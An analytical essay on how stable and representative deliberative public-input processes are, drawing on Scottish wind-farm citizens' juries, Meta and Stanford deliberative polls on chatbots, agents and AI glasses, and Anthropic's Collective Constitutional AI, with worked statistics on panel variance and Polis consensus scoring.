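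No-shows skewed the makeup of the Helensburgh jury the most. Five recruits who thought Scotland should have more wind farms did not attend. Among those who came, 47% wanted fewer wind farms and 20% wanted more, compared with 24% and 45% across all three juries. Only five of the nine women recruited attended, and one of them left because of illness, so the final jury had ten men and four women.

### How far opinions moved

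Jurors filled in a questionnaire at the start and end of each Saturday, so the researchers could separate the effects of the first day, when jurors heard evidence, the weeks in between, and the second day, when jurors discussed and voted. Thompson and colleagues combined the answers into three scales, on which zero is neutral and positive scores are favourable to wind farms. The energy policy scale runs from −12 to +12 and the other two from −14 to +14.

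| Average score | Start of day 1 | End of day 1 | Start of day 2 | End of day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wind power and energy policy** | | | | |
| Coldstream | 2.73 | 0.80 | 1.87 | 0.87 |
| Helensburgh | 0.43 | −6.57 | −6.36 | −8.21 |
| Aberfeldy | 4.28 | 3.22 | 2.11 | 2.28 |
| **Wind farms in the local area** | | | | |
| Coldstream | 0.07 | −0.33 | 0.20 | −0.67 |
| Helensburgh | −1.29 | −6.93 | −6.93 | −5.93 |
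| Aberfeldy | 1.39 | −0.06 | 0.00 | −1.44 |
| **How wind farms are planned** | | | | |
| Coldstream | 4.40 | 2.73 | 3.80 | 2.87 |
| Helensburgh | 1.36 | −3.50 | −5.36 | −5.71 |
| Aberfeldy | 5.33 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 4.44 |

Every jury ended up less favourable on every scale, but Helensburgh moved much further than the others. On energy policy its average fell by 8.6 points, compared with about 2 points in each of the other towns.

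Across all 47 jurors, between 76% and 87% of the total fall on each scale came on the first Saturday, the day of evidence. Helensburgh's 14 jurors alone account for two-thirds of that day's fall on energy policy. The falls were clearly significant when Thompson and colleagues compared each juror's answers before and after the evidence, but none reached the usual 5% threshold when they allowed for similarities between jurors in the same town. However, three towns are too few for that adjustment to be reliable. There was also no control group, although news events are unlikely to explain a seven-point fall within a single day.

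Discussion may still have mattered, because jurors also talked on the first day, over lunch and in small groups that chose questions for the witnesses. They also knew they would have to defend their views later, which Thompson and colleagues think made them take the evidence more seriously. The evidence may have had an advantage because it came first, but the researchers cite citizens' assemblies in Canada that held discussions both before and after the evidence, where the evidence also had the most influence.

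### Finding the witnesses

If opinions change most when people hear evidence, the choice of witnesses matters a lot. Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues (2020) report in *Experts and evidence in deliberation* that the organisers approached 25 people to find seven witnesses. All seven were men, and one was a member of the project's own oversight board, recruited because nobody else could be found. Each jury heard five of them, one giving an overview, two arguing for wind power or wind farms, and two arguing against. Nobody checked the evidence beforehand, and jurors and other witnesses doubted that the "neutral" witness was neutral. A company that ran its panel again might well get different experts simply because the original ones were unavailable.

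However, the Helensburgh and Aberfeldy juries heard the same five witnesses, and after the day of evidence, support for wind power had fallen by 7.0 points in Helensburgh and 1.1 in Aberfeldy. The choice of witnesses can't explain that difference. Coldstream had two different witnesses, one of them from a network of community-owned energy projects. When jurors there explained what had influenced them on the first day, most of their fuller comments were about how wind farms could benefit a community.

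### Three sets of recommendations

The juries produced 42 principles: 12 in Coldstream, 14 in Helensburgh and 16 in Aberfeldy. Researchers sorted these into nine themes and found six of them in all three towns: the right mix of energy sources, the effects of wind farms, the quality of evidence, who should benefit, limits on development, and using less energy. Roberts and Escobar describe the similarities as striking, particularly between Coldstream and Aberfeldy.

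But two principles can share a theme and still point in opposite directions.

| Issue | Coldstream (15 jurors) | Helensburgh (14) | Aberfeldy (18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on wind farms | Limit their number or density in any one area (9 in favour) | Have no wind farms, because of their environmental impact (10) | Control the number of turbines in any region (consensus) |
| Other energy sources | Use all sources, including fossil fuels (10) | Compare the alternatives and choose those whose benefits outweigh the costs (consensus) | Phase out traditional sources in favour of 100% renewables (15) |
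| Role of local people | Involve them in the decision (consensus) | No principle | Let them vote on a proposed wind farm (14) |

The shared themes show that the juries had similar concerns, but a developer needs a rule, and these juries would have supplied different ones.

A 75% threshold, which many citizens' assemblies use, would have removed the sharpest disagreement. The Helensburgh jury's call for no wind farms had 71% support and would have failed, but one more vote would have brought it to 79%, enough to pass. The jurors ranked it joint last in priority among their principles.

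The Coldstream jury reversed its vote on fossil fuels within one afternoon. It first voted ten to five for a proposal to use only renewable energy. It then replaced this with a proposal to use all sources, including fossil fuels, which passed ten to four with one juror unsure. At least five of the 15 jurors must have voted for both. Roberts and Escobar think some of them changed their minds during the discussion, but they also report confusion about the voting procedure and growing exhaustion.

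### Was it the place or the people?

Helensburgh was the only one of the towns with a pending wind farm proposal, and the only one whose jury was short of wind farm supporters. Either could have caused the fall in support. The town is also close to a nuclear submarine base that is a major local employer, and several jurors argued for nuclear power.

Roberts and Escobar put more weight on who took part. They argue that with few supporters in the room, jurors questioned the witnesses one-sidedly and nobody challenged the emerging agreement. Thompson and colleagues accept that the imbalance mattered, but they also see the result as evidence that people resist a change they expect and have no say in. About half of the Helensburgh jurors hadn't heard of the local proposals, which counts against this explanation, unless learning about them during the jury alarmed people.

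The two explanations also overlap. If a pending wind farm turns residents against wind power, even a random Helensburgh jury would contain more opponents than a jury elsewhere. Adding supporters until the jury matched Scotland as a whole would hide a real difference in local opinion, which might be acceptable for a national rule but not for a local one. To separate the effect of the location from the effect of who was chosen, the researchers would have needed several juries in each town, some balanced and some not.

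### Do like-minded groups become more extreme?

Roberts and Escobar interpret the Helensburgh jury using a theory from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. He argues that like-minded people who talk to each other tend to adopt a more extreme version of their original view, because they hear many arguments for their own side and few against it. Several Helensburgh jurors said that the group's agreement had reinforced their opinions, and the one juror who favoured wind farms reported feeling like "the only one".

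The questionnaires fit this theory only in part. A group that polarises should move further in the direction it already leaned, but Helensburgh's average started slightly favourable on energy policy and planning and became strongly unfavourable on both. It started unfavourable only on local wind farms. The largest shift also came on the day of evidence, before the main discussions. One-sided questioning of the witnesses is probably a better explanation than jurors amplifying one another's existing views.

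Experiments on the theory have produced conflicting results. In *Deliberation and Polarization*, 216 people divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organisation. Discussion moved both like-minded and mixed groups towards a fair split, so the like-minded groups did not become more extreme. The effect disappeared once people decided alone again, which suggests that they had followed the group's norms without changing their minds. Dividing money is also quite different from judging a policy when witnesses disagree about the facts.

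Thompson and colleagues describe other studies with conflicting results. One found that opinions polarised less when a facilitator ran the discussion, and another that deliberation moved people away from the extremes. A third found that learning more about an issue can make individuals more extreme. Caluwaerts and colleagues reviewed the research in 2023 and found it about evenly split. Facilitation isn't a complete safeguard, since the Helensburgh jury had the same trained facilitators as the others.

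### How much panels differ by chance

Even without no-shows or local disputes, small panels would often disagree. Suppose that 55% of the population would, after deliberating, support a rule that the chatbot should decline to give an opinion on abortion. If organisers pick $n$ people completely at random and each answers independently, the chance of finding exactly $k$ supporters is

$$P(X=k)=\binom{n}{k}\,0.55^{k}\,0.45^{\,n-k}$$

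On a panel of 40, supporters are in the minority 21% of the time and tied another 10%, so nearly a third of such panels would fail to produce a majority for a rule that most people would support. Supporters are in the minority 35% of the time on a jury of 15, the size of Coldstream's, and less than one time in a thousand on a panel of 1,000.

A higher threshold doesn't solve the problem. If 80% of the population would support a rule, support on a panel of 40 will still fall below 75% about one time in six.

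These figures are too optimistic for a deliberative event, where members of the same group don't answer independently. If members of a group of $m$ people have answers with a correlation of $\rho$, the panel carries only as much information as a smaller number of independent people:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

America in One Room had 523 participants in groups of about 13. With a correlation of 0.05, the denominator is 1.6, so the 523 people provide about as much information as 327 independent people. The loss is greater when everyone deliberates in one room, because then $m$ equals $n$. A single group of 40 provides about as much information as 14 independent people, and adding members cannot raise that number above $1/\rho$, or 20. Organisers who can recruit more participants should therefore add groups rather than enlarge existing ones.

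The Scottish results suggest that the correlation can be much higher than 0.05. The averages and spreads that Thompson and colleagues report for energy policy imply that the correlation between jurors in the same town rose from about 0.05 at the start to about 0.5 at the end. At 0.5, a jury of 15 provides about as much information as two independent people, so it would be misleading to treat jurors who have spent two days together as 15 separate opinions. This is a very rough estimate from only three juries, and it includes any effect of the towns themselves.

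### How bad can a panel's choice be?

A panel that picks the less popular option may do little harm if most people barely mind which option wins. Computer scientists measure this harm with metric distortion, which Caragiannis, Micha and Peters have applied to sortition. The method places people and options on a map, with people closer to the options they like better. The best option is the one with the smallest total distance from everyone in the population. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the chosen option's total distance to the best option's.

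Suppose that a share $s$ of the population prefers the option the panel chose to the best option, and that the two options are a distance of 1 apart. In the worst case, the people who prefer the chosen option stand almost exactly halfway between the two, so they hardly care, while everyone else stands right on the best option. The ratio of the costs is then

$$\frac{\tfrac{s}{2}+(1-s)}{\tfrac{s}{2}}=\frac{2}{s}-1$$

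If the whole population voted, an option with just over half the votes could win, and the ratio could be as high as 3. If a panel wrongly picks an option that only 45% prefer, the ratio could be 3.4, so a mistake of this size adds little to the harm that an ordinary majority vote can do. The ratio could reach 9 if a panel picks an option that only 20% prefer, but a random panel of reasonable size is very unlikely to do that.

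When there are more options, a panel is more likely to differ noticeably from the population by chance on at least one pair of them, but the panel doesn't have to grow in proportion to the number of options. A standard statistical bound shows that 185 people are enough to be 95% sure that the panel's split between two options is within 10 percentage points of the population's. To be equally sure about every pair at once, 375 people are enough for ten options and 610 for a hundred.

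### Volunteers, quotas and dropouts

All these calculations assume that organisers draw their panel at random from the whole population, but in practice they draw it from the minority of invited people who volunteer.

For an assembly of 100 people in Wisconsin, organisers might set quotas of 40 to 44 Democrats, 40 to 44 Republicans and 30 to 36 people with a college degree. Selection algorithms search the volunteers for panels that meet every quota, then pick one by a lottery that is as fair as possible to the volunteers. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) reports that organisers have used one such algorithm in at least 40 assemblies.

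Quotas, and the algorithm that enforces them, can correct for education but not for a difference that nobody has measured. Suppose that half the people in every age group and at every level of education want the chatbot to decline, and that these people are twice as likely to volunteer as the rest. Two-thirds of the volunteers will then want it to decline, and so, on average, will two-thirds of a panel that meets every quota. A larger panel or a second one would have the same bias, so comparing panels would not reveal it, just as it would not reveal the bias of an AI facilitator used in every room. Something similar could happen if people who sign up online to discuss AI are more optimistic about it than the general public.

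Measuring opinions as well as demographics would help. The Scottish recruiters did this by asking about wind farms, and Kyi and colleagues suggest doing the same for attitudes to privacy, although they note that such attitudes are harder to measure than demographic traits. However, a small panel can take only so many quotas, and Ipsos MORI advised the Scottish organisers against setting too many because each one makes it harder to find people who fit.

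The Helensburgh jury also shows that recruiting a balanced group doesn't guarantee a balanced jury. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble!*, looked at who dropped out of 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada. Young people, racial minorities, Indigenous people, and those with the least education or less permanent housing left at higher rates. Organisers often keep alternates on standby, but they have to choose them before they know who will be missing.

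Assos and colleagues built an algorithm that uses data from past assemblies to estimate each member's chance of dropping out, then picks the substitutes most likely to restore the quotas. In tests on data from real assemblies, it kept panels more representative than the usual methods did, with fewer substitutes. Roberts and Escobar also recommend recruiting substitutes. The Helensburgh organisers would have needed substitutes who supported wind farms, and an algorithm could have selected for that only if the quotas had covered opinion on wind farms.

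## Deliberative polls on AI run with Meta and other companies

Since 2022, Meta has worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab on deliberative polls about its technology. The lab recruits a separate panel in each country and gives all the panels the same proposals. Each forum is therefore like the Scottish comparison, but larger and between countries instead of towns.

### Four panels in 2023

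Over a weekend in October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how AI chatbots should treat their users, while a control group of 1,108 only answered the surveys. The agenda had 38 proposals on matters such as what a chatbot may remember, how human it should seem and whether users may have romantic relationships with it. The table shows the percentage in favour of some of these proposals before and after the event, as reported in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024).

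| Chatbots should... | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations, even if the user is not informed | 41.6 to 30.2 | 33.7 to 24.7 | 44.9 to 37.9 | 43.7 to 34.0 |
| Use past conversations if the user is informed and can delete them | 77.4 to 83.4 | 78.2 to 81.4 | 74.6 to 87.8 | 67.3 to 78.0 |
| Offer friendly companionship only, not romance | 72.5 to 78.2 | 77.7 to 77.8 | 69.5 to 76.6 | 67.6 to 72.8 |
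| Use data such as the user's online activity to personalise replies | 69.6 to 65.0 | 32.6 to 32.1 | 56.5 to 58.5 | 46.6 to 43.4 |

The panels ended within 14 points of each other on the first three proposals. They split on using data on online activity, which majorities supported in Brazil and Spain but not in Germany or the United States. When the proposal required the user's permission, majorities in all four countries supported it. Meta could therefore have written one rule for all four countries if it asked for permission, but not if it used the data by default.

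Participants were still sensitive to wording after deliberating. In Brazil, 63.7% agreed that users should be able to interact with chatbots "in any way they desire within legal bounds", whether or not they are informed. Only 37.7% agreed that informed users should be able to use chatbots in any way they like, "including romantic relationships". Romantic conversation with a chatbot is presumably legal, so the first proposal already allowed it, even for uninformed users. A developer could write two contradictory rules from the answers the same Brazilians gave on the same day. In the United States, the two answers differed by only 5 points.

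Other results were too close to determine a rule. Before deliberating, the largest group of Americans (33.6%) said a chatbot should tell users in every response that it is a bot. Afterwards, 39% said it should tell them when they first register, and 37% said periodically. The panel had 393 participants, so a second one could easily have reversed the order of those two options. Only 3% thought the chatbot never needed to tell users, so a second panel would almost certainly also have said that users should be told.

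### Participants compared with controls

To estimate the effect of deliberation, Chang and colleagues subtracted the change in the average rating of controls, who did not deliberate, from the participants' change. When Americans rated the use of past conversations without telling the user on a scale from 0 to 10, the participants' average fell from 5.11 to 4.15 and the controls' from 5.14 to 4.77. The estimated effect was therefore about −0.6, and the controls' average fell by more than a third as much as the participants'.

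The researchers made this comparison for 36 proposals in each of the four countries, or 144 times. Thirty of the effects were statistically significant: 11 in Spain, 8 in Germany, 7 in Brazil and 4 in the United States. Chance alone would produce about seven. Deliberation did change some opinions, but on most proposals the researchers could not distinguish its effect from that of simply answering the survey twice. (Effects smaller than about half a point rarely reached significance, so there may have been many small ones.)

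Chang and colleagues argue that opinions that didn't change also count as considered judgments, because participants kept them after hearing the counterarguments. That is reasonable. The lack of change is also a good sign for stability, since a result that hardly depends on the discussion can't depend much on who led it. But it also suggests that an ordinary survey would have given Meta most of the same answers for less money.

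No effect was significant in all four countries, but two were significant in every country except Germany. Participants became less willing to let chatbots use past conversations without telling the user, and more willing if users could see and delete their history. On two other proposals, the effects went in opposite directions in different countries. For example, deliberation lowered support in Brazil, and raised it in Spain, for drawing on the perspectives of international organisations even when they conflict with local ones.

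The other reversal is less convincing. Deliberation seemed to make Germans more willing to let people use a chatbot's help in a relationship without telling the other person, whereas Brazilians became less willing. But the German participants' average fell only slightly, from 3.16 to 3.04, and the apparent increase arose because the German control group's average fell further, from 3.88 to 3.31. The two German groups had differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before deliberation, compared with one to three in the other countries.

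Uneven dropout may be part of the reason. Of the people invited to deliberate, 39% did so, while 74% of the controls completed the second survey. People willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may differ from those who only fill in a survey. Only about one in ten of the people whom the polling firm YouGov first interviewed ended up deliberating. About 60% of participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar. YouGov weighted the results by traits such as age, gender and education, but this can't correct for an unusual interest in AI.

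### The forums of 2024 and 2025

The next forum, in October 2024, was about AI agents, which carry out tasks for users as well as answering questions. According to Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, 887 people took part in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. They discussed how proactive and personalised agents should be, and how agents and users should interact. About 1,000 other people served as controls.

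Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that participants wanted users to actively choose what an agent remembers, rather than have memory on by default or be asked only once. They were also more willing to let agents help with human relationships if the other person knew. Majorities in all four countries had supported that condition in 2023.

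In November 2025, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta for an industry-wide forum with 503 participants in India and the United States. The main questions were how people should use AI agents and where they see the most value in them. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes the findings without percentages. Participants supported agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks. They were cautious about medical and financial tasks, but more open to them if users gave final approval. They wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, and preferred agents to ask users about their culture instead of guessing it from their location or language.

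In the same month, Meta and the lab held a separate forum on AI glasses, with 319 participants in the United States and about 250 in India. American support for letting users decide when the glasses record rose from 72.5% to 85.5% (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). The controls closely matched the American participants on age, gender and education, and the two groups' opinions before the event differed significantly on only two proposals. Americans preferred to let individuals set the rules in public places, while Indians slightly preferred governments, according to the lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables*.

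The American panel also rated three proposals under two wordings, one about the present and one about a future ten years away in which many people wear AI glasses. The wording made little difference to the most and least popular proposals. Support for the third, that the glasses should work out what to record but ask permission first, rose from 41.3% to 46.0% under the present wording and fell from 46.9% to 40.5% under the future one. Neither change in the average rating was statistically significant, but an organiser who had used only one wording might have reported a rise or a fall, depending on which they chose.

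Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes the industry forum as aiming for informed opinion that can provide "durable steers". But much of the change in opinion after America in One Room disappeared within ten months. To find out whether the views on agents last longer, the lab would have to survey the same people again, preferably after they had used an agent for a while, since imagining the future is different from living through it.

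### What recurred

Participants in all the forums wanted to know what an AI system is doing and to have some control over it. In more than one forum, they also viewed AI more favourably after deliberation. The table gives the percentage who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives, based on a combination of three survey questions.

| Year | Country | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% |
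| 2023 | Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| 2023 | Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| 2023 | United States | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| 2024 | India | 71.3% | 83.1% |
| 2024 | Nigeria | 77.2% | 88.7% |
| 2024 | Saudi Arabia | 75.5% | 83.9% |
| 2024 | South Africa | 62.7% | 63.8% |
| 2024 | Turkey | 76.0% | 87.8% |
| 2025 | United States | 38.2% | 47.2% |

The percentage rose in all ten panels, though these figures don't subtract the change in the control groups. The discussions and briefings may have persuaded people, but some participants also tried the technology. In 2023, the share of American participants who had used a chatbot rose from 59.5% to 71.3% between the two surveys.

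The United States is the only country that appears twice in the table. After deliberation, the 2025 panel was 7.2 points less positive than the 2023 panel. (The lab's text gives the fall as 9.7 points, which doesn't match its table.) Chance alone could produce a gap of about 7 points between samples of this size, so the difference is of borderline statistical significance. The gap before deliberation was larger, at 11.6 points. Americans may have become more sceptical of AI over those two years, and deliberation may have removed some of the difference. But the gap after deliberation may also reflect the topics discussed, since one panel had just spent a weekend on chatbots and the other had discussed glasses.

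Some results did not recur. In 2023, participants in all four countries became more likely to agree that people will feel less lonely with AI chatbots, with increases ranging from 0.1 points in Brazil to 10.6 in Spain. In 2024, a similar statement about AI lost support. The countries, wording and technology had all changed, so it's impossible to tell which of these caused the difference.

The successes are limited evidence of stability for the same reason. Americans took part in 2023 and 2025, and Indians in 2024 and 2025, but the proposals changed as the subject moved from chatbots to agents and glasses. Participants repeatedly favored information and consent, which few people would oppose in the abstract. A developer can't tell from that broad preference whether an agent should ask before every purchase or only before those over $100. Repeating a few specific proposals word for word in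 the same country would have been a much better test.

### Averages and people who trade places

Goyal and colleagues applied Kendall's tau, their measure of reshuffling in Meta's 2022 forum on virtual worlds, to the 2023 forum as well. In symbols, it is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of people, $C$ is the number of pairs that keep their order between the two surveys, and $D$ is the number that swap order. Suppose five members of the imaginary company's panel rate the proposal that its chatbot should decline to give an opinion on abortion.

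| Participant | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 4 |
| Ben | 4 | 6 |
| Carla | 5 | 2 |
| Dev | 6 | 5 |
| Eva | 8 | 8 |

Five people make ten pairs. Carla drops below both Ana and Ben, and Ben overtakes Dev, so three pairs swap and seven keep their order. This gives $\tau = (7-3)/10 = 0.4$. Both surveys contain the same list of scores, so the average is 5 in each. But Ben has gone from opposing the proposal to supporting it, and Carla has gone from neutral to firmly against.

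Deliberation changed people's order relative to one another on a question more than re-surveying did for 97% of questions in 2022 and 41 of 44 (93%) in 2023. Goyal and colleagues see this as a sign that people reconsidered their positions instead of all shifting in the same direction.

The effect was consistent but small. On the median question in 2023, $\tau$ was 0.327 for deliberators and 0.385 for controls, which means that about 34% of pairs changed order among deliberators and 31% among controls. The same people answered all 41 questions, so the results are not independent confirmations. If those who spent a weekend deliberating were more ready than the controls to change any answer, the gap would appear on almost every question.

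Some of the swaps are trivial too. Many people give the same score on an 11-point scale, and Goyal and colleagues break these ties at random. Two people who tie in one survey and differ by a single point in the other therefore count as having swapped half the time. This affects controls as well, so the comparison is still fair, but it makes opinions look less stable than they are.

Deliberation's effect on agreement differed between 2022 and 2023. In 2022 the deliberators' opinions converged less than the controls', but in 2023 they converged more, with a median fall in variance of 9.3% compared with 5.8% for the controls. Among deliberators, disagreement grew on 39% of questions in 2022 and 9% in 2023.

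A company that trains its model on averages can't use $\tau$ to tell whether its target is stable. If all five people in the example raised their scores by two points, $\tau$ would be 1 even though the average would rise from 5 to 7. The company would learn more from the average of a second panel.

Opposite shifts in opinion that cancel out in the average matter more if the company adapts its model to different groups of users. In Spain in 2023, the average rating for letting users interact with chatbots in any legal way they like barely moved, from 5.56 to 5.66, but support fell among participants aged 18 to 24 and rose among older participants. A single rule for Spain could have stayed the same, but a separate rule for young Spaniards would have needed to change. The younger group had only 30 to 35 people, though, so a second panel might not show the same split.

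### National and Colorado panels

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab came closer to repeating a deliberation in October 2025, when 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed AI regulation, with control groups of 273 and 67. According to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, the proposals came from the Colorado Consumer AI Act, which is about software that makes predictions and decisions about people, not about chatbots. Topics included AI in the workplace, health care and housing, and the legal responsibilities of companies that build and use it.

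Both panels worked on the same subject in the same month, which removes two of the difficulties in comparing Meta's forums. But the Colorado panel was too small for a precise comparison. If about half of each panel supports a proposal, and every answer is independent, the standard error of the difference between them is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{202}+\frac{0.25}{52}} \approx 0.078$$

or 7.8 percentage points. Only a gap of about 15 points or more would be statistically significant, and allowing for the influence of discussion groups would raise that further. If Coloradans really differed from other Americans by 10 points, a comparison like this would detect it only about a quarter of the time. A lack of significant differences between the two panels would therefore be weak evidence that the result is stable.

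A significant difference would also be hard to interpret, because Coloradans may have heard more about their own state's law. If the lab had split the same 254 places between two national panels, the threshold would have fallen to about 12 points, and any gap would have reflected the panels rather than where participants lived.

### Who chooses the questions

A company that helps choose the agenda can leave out questions it would rather not ask. Meta selected the countries for the 2023 forum, and the industry forum covered questions that AI companies were already considering, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*. The 2023 participants rated several proposals about using people's conversations to improve their experience, but none about using those conversations to sell advertising. A second panel with the same agenda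 would have the same gap, even if its answers closely matched the first panel's.

Some people object to the companies' involvement altogether. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that gathers public views on AI, advised the industry forum. When it announced this in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, one reader replied that users "already don't trust the institutions & organizations you've partnered with".

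The organisers use several safeguards. An advisory committee vetted the 2023 briefing materials and supplied many of the experts. For the industry forum, the reviewers included the Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for Democracy and Technology and academics from two Indian institutions. Meta also publishes the results so that other companies, researchers and governments can use them, as its governance director explains in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024). Involving six companies makes it harder for any one of them to bias the agenda, although all six may have similar reasons to want the public to accept AI agents.

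These safeguards work better against a slanted briefing than against a missing question, because checking a briefing for balance doesn't add an omitted topic, such as advertising, to the agenda. Not all participants found the process neutral. In the forum on AI glasses, 20% of American participants agreed that the automated discussion platform sometimes tried to influence their group's opinions.

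The results are some evidence against the suspicion that the forums simply produce what Meta wants. Participants came to like AI more, but in all four countries they also turned against letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user, a result that would not suit a company seeking permission to collect as much data as possible.

### Effects on products

Meta says in *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* that the forum helped shape some of its most basic choices about the design of its AI products, and informed its strategy on when chatbots can be personalised and what they can remember. These claims are about product design, which can change without any change to a model's training. For example, a setting that lets users delete their history doesn't require a new training target.

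It is also hard to tell whether a forum changed a company's plans or only agreed with them. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said that the industry forum's results "underscore the importance of our key focus areas", which is compatible with Cohere having changed nothing. Meta concluded from the 2024 forum that the public in those countries broadly supports personalised AI within limits, whereas the Stanford summary put more emphasis on consent and on participants' discomfort with agents that act without explaining themselves. Both are fair readings of the results, but they could lead a product team to quite different decisions.

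To show that a forum affected its decisions, a company would have to record its plans beforehand and then publish what it changed. For example, the forum would have made a difference if Meta had intended its chatbots to remember conversations without telling users, and added a notice after participants objected. Participants would only have confirmed Meta's plan if it already included the notice.

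## Collective Constitutional AI, from public votes to a trained model

Meta used its forums mainly to inform product design. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) went further and trained a model using principles from about 1,000 Americans. Huang and colleagues published the votes, their calculations and many of their judgment calls, so readers can follow the input from recruitment to the finished model and see where another reasonable choice might have changed the result.

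### Recruiting and screening participants

The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population on age, gender, income and geography, but its tools did not allow matching on race. The team had considered recruiting through social media adverts, its own contacts, or groups such as Black in AI and Women in Machine Learning. Any of these would probably have produced a panel with more specific concerns about AI.

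To take part, people had to say that they had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it. In pilots without this filter, people submitted confused or off-topic statements, even after the team tried other ways of explaining the subject. The team assumed the filter wouldn't bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023.

Participants had to have both talked and read about AI in the past few months, a much stricter condition than having heard of ChatGPT. This filter probably excluded most of the public, and people who talk about AI may want different things from it. Matching participants to the public on age and income can't correct for that difference. Admitting everyone and spending an hour teaching them about chatbots might have produced different statements, but it would have required a bigger budget.

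### Starting statements and moderation

Participants used Polis, an open-source platform that shows people one short statement at a time and asks them to agree, disagree or pass. After 30 votes, they could add their own statements for others to vote on. The organisers supplied 21 starting statements because people in pilots without examples had often been unsure what to write. Seven of the 21 drew on the constitution that Anthropic already used for Claude.

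Huang and colleagues think these starting statements are unlikely to have made a material difference, since only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. But at least nine of the 21 reappear in the final public constitution, alone or merged with similar statements. Five of those nine came from Anthropic's constitution. One is about respecting the human rights to freedom, universal equality and fair treatment, which Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) gives as an example of similarity between the two documents. Participants did vote for it, and might have written something like it anyway. Still, some of the agreement between the public and the company exists because participants were given the company's ideas to vote on.

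Participants submitted 1,127 statements. CIP alone moderated them, using criteria agreed in advance, and 275 remained. It removed statements that were duplicates, nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand, and rewrote others. It also removed requests that training couldn't satisfy, such as "The AI should report illegal activity".

Another moderator could reasonably have kept that statement. A chatbot in 2023 had no way to report a crime, but an AI agent with access to email does, so the reason for leaving the statement out may not last. Keeping it would have shown whether the public wanted an AI to inform on its users, a much more contentious question than whether it should be polite.

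Participants cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each, so a typical participant voted on only about one in seven of the 275 statements. The published average of 34 votes per person seems to be the average per submitted statement.

### The consensus score

The team chose among the 275 statements using a measure that Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, developed for the platform. The software first sorts participants into groups whose members voted alike, filling in each missing vote with the average for that statement. It tries between two and five groups and keeps the number that separates people most clearly. Here it found two groups, with 708 and 386 members before the team removed invalid participants.

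The group-aware consensus score of a statement $s$ multiplies the estimated chance of agreement in each group $g$:

$$GAC(s)=\prod_{g} P_g(s), \qquad P_g(s)=\frac{1+A_g}{2+N_g}$$

Here $N_g$ is the number of people in the group who voted on the statement and $A_g$ is the number who agreed. The added 1 and 2 pull the estimate towards one half when there are few votes. A score of 1 would mean that everyone in every group agrees.

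Suppose that someone submits "The chatbot should decline to give opinions on abortion", and that 89 of 98 voters in the larger group agree, as do 40 of 48 in the smaller one. The score is

$$\frac{90}{100}\times\frac{41}{50}=0.738$$

The lowest score among statements included in the constitution was about 0.723, so this statement would be included. If one more person in the smaller group had disagreed instead of agreeing, the score would have been 0.72 and the statement would have been left out. Another random sample of the same size would typically move the score by about 0.06. The median score was 0.70, just under the cut-off, so a second sample would probably have swapped a fair number of statements in and out.

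Multiplying the two groups' agreement rates protects the smaller group, since a statement can't score well if that group dislikes it. If 95% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one agree with a statement, about 86% of people agree overall, but the score is only 0.67. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74, though ranking by overall support would treat the two as equal.

The score also penalises statements submitted late, because fewer people see them. If only ten people see a statement, seven in one group and three in the other, and all ten agree, it scores 8/9 × 4/5 = 0.71 and fails. Polis shows new statements more often to compensate, but Small and colleagues acknowledge that earlier statements still collect more votes.

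The score also depends on the number of groups, even if nobody changes their mind. A statement that 87% of every group supports scores 0.76 with two groups and 0.66 with three. Huang and colleagues took the highest-ranked statements instead of fixing a cut-off in advance, so a third group would have lowered the rank of any statement it disliked without in itself shortening the constitution.

A rerun might not find the same groups. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, examined 119 Polis conversations and found that the groups the platform exports cannot be reproduced from the votes alone. This is partly because the software starts each new calculation from the result of the previous one, so the order in which votes arrive can affect the groups. Huang and colleagues published their own calculations, which makes their grouping easier to check than most.

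### From statements to principles

The ranking of public statements had no natural cut-off, so the team matched the length of the company's constitution, in which it counted 95 separate ideas. Two people independently broke the public statements down into ideas and settled their disagreements by consensus. The team then took statements from the top of the ranking until it had 95 ideas. This made the two models easier to compare and reduced the risk that training would fail, but it also meant that the length of the company's document determined how much public agreement a statement needed. If the team had matched the document's 58 principles instead of its 95 ideas, the cut-off would have been higher and the public constitution shorter.

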